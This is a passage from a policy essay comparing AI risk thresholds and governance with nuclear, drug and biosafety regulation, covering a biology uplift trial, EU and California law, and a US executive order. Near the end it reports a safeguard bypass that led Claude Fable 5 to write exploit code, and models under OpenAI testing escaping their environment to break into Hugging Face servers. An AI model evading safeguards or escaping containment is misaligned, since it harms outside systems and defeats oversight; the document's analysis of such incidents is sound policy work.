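The strongest evidence that AI's dangers can be measured properly comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked in a BSL-2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with every known AI tool blocked.

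The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

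Hong and colleagues registered the endpoint before the participants started. They registered the statistical analysis plan during the trial, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before judging them. The plan followed the drug regulators' guidance on estimands, so it kept the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions in the analysis and counted whatever they did not finish as failed. Participants knew whether they had an AI model, which no design could have prevented.

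Hong and colleagues made two changes after registration. They replaced their planned statistical test, which works poorly when very few people succeed, with one suited to small numbers. They also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had supplied too little DNA for that figure to be realistic. They made both changes before the unblinding and disclosed them, much as Pfizer did when it dropped its first interim analysis. They had also specified how to count the virus, which the tenfold condition in EcoHealth's grant did not do.

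| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models made no detectable difference to the primary endpoint. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, although this analysis was partly exploratory. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with the models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

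The trial was too small for an outcome this rare. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. So a developer cannot use it to show that models give no meaningful help. It is much better evidence that AI helped less than the planners and forecasters expected, since both had predicted that it would more than double the success rate.

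The result applies only to the models of mid-2025 and to people who were new to laboratory work and, in many cases, to serious use of AI. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. They struggled most with the DNA task, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real weapon-maker would have to do.

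The researchers published the trial in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then the companies had released newer models. Drug trials take longer, but the molecule on sale afterwards is the one that the patients took. A company can therefore rarely use an uplift trial to decide whether to release the model tested. The trial could still help to calibrate cheaper tests. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology questions when these novices were failing at the bench, so the written questions exaggerated the practical help. If researchers repeated the trial every year or so, they could see whether that gap was closing. When the AEC set its embrittlement limits, it similarly tied a formula that engineers could use every day to a small number of experiments on real cladding.

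### From a test score to a risk of harm

A novice who can grow cells would still need to do much more to cause an epidemic. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

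Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as better in principle, because they set limits directly on what people want to avoid. Such thresholds also make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after it knows what risk it is running. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce a low one. The NRC reached a comfortable figure for Davis-Besse by averaging seven weeks of risk over a whole year. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide what level of risk they will accept, use it to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set the acceptable level, since doing so means weighing harms to the public against benefits and costs.

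Anterola and colleagues tried to carry out the middle step for all the leading companies by deriving shared minimum thresholds. For the misuse of AI, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year times the chance that an attack succeeds times the harm from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An AI model that raises the success rate to 15% adds $50 million a year.

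Cybercrime leaves enough records to put rough numbers into this formula. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions, giving the public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. They compare this with the $1 billion in damage that California's law uses to help define a catastrophe. To keep the added damage below that threshold, a developer's safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

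These numbers are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrations. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other routine crime, and they leave out any help AI gives the people defending against it. California's figure refers to a single incident, while theirs adds up a year of mostly small ones. They argue that harm from public access would exceed $1 billion even at the low end of the estimates. This seems right on their assumptions, since a fifth of $68 billion is still nearly $14 billion. Whether restricted access would be safe enough depends on figures that nobody has measured, such as how often a criminal gets past an identity check.

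Anterola and colleagues do not put a number on the risk from biological weapons, because none of the three inputs is available. Sophisticated attacks are so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Nuclear engineers also have few core melts to study, but they can count how often individual pumps and valves fail and multiply the results. Anterola and colleagues would like to do the same with the stages of an attack, from choosing a microbe to releasing it, but experts have not yet estimated AI's effect on each stage in a way that companies accept. The team also found no single biology test that covers every stage, is accepted by several companies, and is still hard enough to measure current models.

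Breaking an attack into stages shows why a high score on a written test can mislead. Suppose a plotter has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and then a one in 1,000 chance of carrying it out. An AI model that makes the planning perfect raises the overall chance from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, which is still small. Anterola and colleagues therefore want their future biology threshold to count only help with the hard physical stages. But they also want to express it as a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of success, and perfect planning does double that chance. If expected harm is what matters, a doubling counts the same whichever stage it comes from. Their restriction makes more sense as a guide to the future, because once planning is perfect, AI can raise the risk further only by helping with the physical stages, where it could raise it many times over.

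The novice trial provides a small part of the missing data by measuring how often similar people, with and without AI, succeed at several laboratory stages. Repeating it with larger groups and better models could provide more.

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate the harm from AI that speeds up AI research, since nothing like it has happened before. They propose a shared minimum threshold based on speed, which a model would cross if it caused AI progress to be at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.66 times faster than the trend on the benchmark scores that Anthropic published. A company whose AI doubled its rate of progress for ten years would never cross this shared threshold, although it would meet the threshold in Anthropic's own policy in the first year.

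### When nuclear power was new

AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a discussion of risk thresholds for frontier AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Some participants said AI is too new and too general for the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

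The reply is correct about the dates. The AEC set its 25 rem siting limit in 1962 without a record of civilian accidents or an estimate of how likely one was, and the number has remained in use in some form ever since.

But the AEC's early limits were not limits on probability. The NRC first adopted those in its 1986 safety goals, more than 30 years after Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Setting such limits earlier would probably have done little good. If the AEC had in 1971 adopted today's core-damage limit of one in 10,000 a year, its staff's estimate at the time would have made every plant seem 10,000 times safer than necessary. Four years later, the Rasmussen study's estimate would have made plants seem only twice as safe as necessary.

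The AEC could do without probabilities because it knew a good deal about which radiation doses were dangerous and what would damage a reactor core. Scientists had recommended limits on radiation exposure since the 1930s, so people could judge a dose in rem before anyone had built a power reactor. Engineers could calculate how much heat a core would produce after shutdown, and could heat cladding in a furnace to see when it broke. AI developers have no comparable measure. They know roughly how much harm a pandemic or a large cyberattack does, but they can't tell from a test score how much more likely a model makes one.

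The AEC's habit of assuming that the accident had already happened is the part of the early nuclear approach that transfers best to AI. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a capable criminal has got hold of an account, or that thieves are already inside the company's network, and require the developer to show that its safeguards hold. No one would have to estimate how often this happens. But the assumed accident may be the wrong one, as Three Mile Island showed, though even there the containment held.

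The AEC also had time, with twelve years between the siting rule and the five cooling criteria. Cladding changed slowly enough that the resulting limits stayed useful for decades. By contrast, no model released before 2026 completed the whole attack on AISI's simulated network, but by April 2026 one was completing it in more than half of its attempts.

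## Who decides, what happens in doubt, and how criteria are changed

AI tests go out of date quickly, so someone has to keep revising the criteria that rely on them, often while the model is already on sale. In the older fields, law or long custom mostly determines who may revise a criterion and what happens to the microbe, reactor or drug in the meantime. AI developers have made most of these decisions themselves, although governments have begun to take over some of them since 2025.

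### Five features in four fields

The table describes American practice for the three older fields.

| | Biosafety | Nuclear power | Drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criterion | CDC and NIH recommend containment; CDC and USDA write the legal list | The NRC | The company proposes, the FDA agrees or objects | Mostly the developer |
| Who judges whether it is met | The institution's own committee | The company calculates and tests, the NRC checks | The FDA, from the trial data | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |
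| Who has to prove the case | Whoever wants less containment than recommended | The company before licensing; in practice often the NRC afterwards | The company | The developer, if its own policy requires it |
| What happens in doubt | Usually stricter containment | Repair within a time limit or shut down | The drug usually stays off the market | Usually release with extra safeguards |
| How the criterion changes | Public rulemaking for the list; the manual when needed | Public rulemaking, with exemptions and amendments on record | Written agreement, or a finding that a new scientific issue has emerged | The developer rewrites its policy |

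Drug companies are the most similar to AI developers in how they set criteria, because they write the first draft themselves. Pfizer chose its own endpoint and worked out how many cases would count as success at each analysis of the data. But the FDA had already published the 50% minimum for efficacy, and Pfizer could not sell the vaccine until the FDA was satisfied.

Companies also do most of the measuring in every field. The FDA does not run drug trials, and NRC staff did not carry out the construction tests at Vogtle. But the older regulators can demand the underlying records and refuse permission if those records don't support the company's conclusion. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic let it. It could publish its disagreement but could not change the company's decision.

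When evidence is weak, the decision often depends on who has to prove the case. The biology trial with novices detected no benefit from AI models on its main outcome, but could easily have missed one. That finding favours release if a critic must prove that a model is dangerous, but is of little use to a developer who must prove that it is safe. Anthropic accepted the burden of proving safety in its 2024 policy, but applied it more strictly to Claude Opus 4 than to Claude Opus 4.6.

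What happens in doubt depends a lot on whether the product is already in use. A new drug stays off the market while the FDA decides, so the company has a reason to provide the evidence quickly. A running reactor keeps running unless someone stops it, which is why Davis-Besse was so hard to shut down when no time limit in its licence required it. An AI model is like a new drug until its release and like a running reactor afterwards. Delay also hurts an AI developer more than a drug company, because a drug may sell for a decade and a model may be out of date in six months.

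In the older fields, the people who change a criterion are usually not the people it restricts. The NRC, not the plant's owner, changes a repair deadline, and the FDA official who can withdraw from a special protocol assessment must give a scientific reason. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy and publishes a log of the changes, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

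### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to developers setting these limits at all. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only estimate risks, and elected representatives and the public should decide how much risk people should bear.

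One of Starr's examples shows why the second job is not technical. If one accident disables one person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each, both cause 365 days of disability, but many people would consider the first much worse. No measurement can show whether they are right. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, which matched the risks people accept in everyday life. British nuclear regulators use the same figure for the public today.

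Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers and the safety organisations around them now do both jobs. They say these groups justify looser limits by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that nuclear engineers accepted limits set by others even during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Their main concern is military AI, which they want to meet the safety standards that already apply to weapons and critical equipment.

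The AEC set the first siting limits while it was responsible for promoting the nuclear industry, and the public had little influence on the cooling criteria until opponents contested them at the hearings of 1972 and 1973. Starr had also worked for a company that was trying to commercialise reactors. But the AEC's commissioners were public officials who published their reasons, and opponents could question its experts in a public hearing. No AI developer's threshold has gone through a similar process.

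The Cold War comparison also leaves out that the United States and the Soviet Union were competing over weapons, so strict limits on an American power plant did not help the Soviet Union. Neither side held back alone for long, and both kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until they signed a treaty against it in 1963. This supports the developers' claim that competitors rarely stop on their own. But the solution was an agreement between governments, which the laboratories that built the bombs did not write.

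Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing the technology's benefits against its possible harm. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and government or third-party inspectors check them at the start and repeatedly afterwards. In AI, Özcan finds, a developer watches for a "loosely defined state or condition" and may then take a loosely defined step, with no mandatory outside oversight.

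This fairly describes most developers' policies, but the contrast is sharper than the record supports. The NRC adopted its numerical safety goals late, and they trigger no action. The FDA has no general figure for acceptable risk. Including biosafety, which Özcan does not cover, would have weakened the contrast further, since a university largely decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

Developers have two main replies. The first is that one company cannot keep to limits that its rivals ignore, which was Anthropic's reason for ending its unconditional commitment to pause. The older fields suggest that this is a good argument for rules that bind everyone. A drug company that runs a careful trial does not lose its market to one that skips it, because the FDA keeps untested drugs off sale. Anthropic accepts this, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it asks for "strong regulation" that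 applies equally to all frontier developers. But a national regulator has less power over a foreign model that anyone can download, so such rules would solve only part of the problem.

The second reply is that rigid rules go out of date, as Anthropic's self-replication threshold and the NRC's oxidation limit did. But the NRC kept its limit in force, backed by annual checks, while it considered a new one. The need to update rules is a reason for a faster procedure, but it doesn't determine who should run it. A regulator could revise AI thresholds every six months, but it would probably need more staff and firmer deadlines than nuclear regulators have had, since the NRC spent eleven years on two petitions.

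### Laws that make developers write criteria

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring developers to set criteria. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

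Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer must define risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. For each risk, at least one tier must lie above the model's present ability, so that the developer always has a next tier defined. Anthropic made a similar promise in its first policy and dropped it in March 2025.

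Developers also have less freedom to choose what to measure. The code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework three months before the code appeared, and Anthropic's main policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks, so each had to cover a risk it had left out.

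Under the code, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case elicitation was weak, users later discover new abilities, or attackers get round the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before continuing, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

Developers still decide where to set the tiers and what "acceptable" means, and the Commission does not approve the tiers in advance. Developers may revise their frameworks, but they must record what changed and why, and give the Commission an unredacted copy. This is similar to a drug company's meeting with the FDA before a large trial, except that the Commission does not have to reply.

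Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are similar to the NRC's over reactors, but the Commission has no list of findings that would oblige it to use them.

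California took a lighter approach. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies its main duties to developers above the computing threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they test for them and what safeguards they apply. They must follow that framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

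SB 53 does not set thresholds, require a particular test or an outside audit, or oblige a developer to hold back a dangerous model. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can legally raise the threshold first, as long as it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law counts as large.

Even so, SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to reinterpret its own policy. Because of the law, the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a possible breach of state law and not only a broken promise. But the law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since they can be fined for breaking a precise commitment but not for making a vague one. The European requirement that tiers be measurable encourages precision.

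### A threshold without a required action

The US government has no comparable law, but in 2026 it intervened more forcefully than either Europe or California. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its third section gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, would make that decision in consultation with other officials.

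They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer ask whether a model counted as covered. The developer could also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

This section of the order cannot be read as authority for any mandatory licence or approval. Some people in the administration had wanted a mandatory process, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks and economic official Ryan Baasch pushed for the ban on licensing, and Sacks also secured the 30-day limit.

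The order therefore has some parts of a trigger criterion. It identifies what is tested, the kind of ability measured and who decides, and it provides for a secret cutoff. It doesn't specify what the government will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Officials get a month with the model, and then the developer may release it. Its benchmarks also cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

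### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations that defend software. Three days later, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

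Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had given it ninety minutes to comply, according to a legal complaint by the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

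The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and reported that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that all the models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

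Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the Commerce Department had most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, though the government had not then published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The law lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. It also exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and from ordinary court review. The department had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had not used one to cut off every foreign national in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

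The executive order's ban on licensing did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. Ten days after the President ruled out a mandatory system in that section, a company needed permission under a different law to sell its main product.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model that Anthropic itself described as exceptionally capable at hacking, and officials could not be sure how far the method could be extended. Hospital laboratories also adopt stricter handling on mere suspicion of anthrax, but CDC published that recommendation in advance, and following it does not close the hospital. Nobody had told developers that a partial bypass would lead to a model being taken off the market. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government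 and others, and had warned publicly that some bypasses would succeed.

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. This seems right if the standard was that any bypass is unacceptable, since no developer has prevented them all. Officials may have meant something narrower, but without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell which models would fail.

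In its defence, Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave users nothing they could not get from other companies' models. Its first policy had ruled out using other companies' models as the baseline. The argument is stronger for a recall than for a first release, because withdrawing Fable 5 did not remove the ability from anyone who could use GPT-5.5. As a general rule, though, it would allow danger to rise slowly without any single company crossing a threshold.

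The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June its secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

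Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. It reported that the government's AI testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the controls were lifted after 18 days without any published finding that the product had been unsafe or had since become safe. Lutnick's published words show only that he considered the safeguards "appropriate".

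On the day of the first relaxation, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The government had requested rather than ordered the restriction, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market.

Anthropic now proposes to score each bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. The scale would give developers and officials a common measure, which they lacked in June. To serve as a criterion, it would also need a score at which the government acts, a specified action, and someone other than the developers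 to approve changes. Anthropic has described the response only for the most severe cases, such as a bypass that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. In those cases, it would begin deploying protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August 2026. On 4 August the White House went through it with a selected group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The White House decided not to publish the text, although the executive order classifies the benchmarks and the coverage threshold but not the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the White House does not feel obliged to "broadcast" a document merely because it is unclassified.

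Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves little time to fix a problem.

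The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed one, as Anthropic did in June. Officials may have judged that open models are not yet as capable as closed ones, or that restrictions would favour Chinese open models. Outsiders can only guess, because they have neither the text nor the officials' reasons.

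There are good arguments for keeping some of this secret. A published list of hacking tests would show attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to look safe on those tests. The NRC similarly describes in general terms the armed attack that a nuclear plant must be able to resist, but keeps the number of attackers and their weapons confidential. It still publishes the rule, including who must comply with it, and the plants' owners know the details. Protect Democracy asked for similar disclosure of the procedure, the participants and the criteria for access, without the classified benchmarks.

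Secrecy about the procedure also affects people who test AI professionally. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had all published detailed accounts of the incident. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that none of the people working on remedies could find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

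Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages with nearly all of the substance blacked out (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The AI evaluation framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) listed which models it covers and who may read it among the open questions. The White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

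The companies that attended the August briefings know more than the public does, so the framework may work for them as a set of criteria fixed in advance. But even for them, the government has not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it has already shown that it can act under a different law. A developer preparing a model for release in December 2026 can learn from the NSA whether it is covered, but the government has not published which finding would lead to another order like the one in June.
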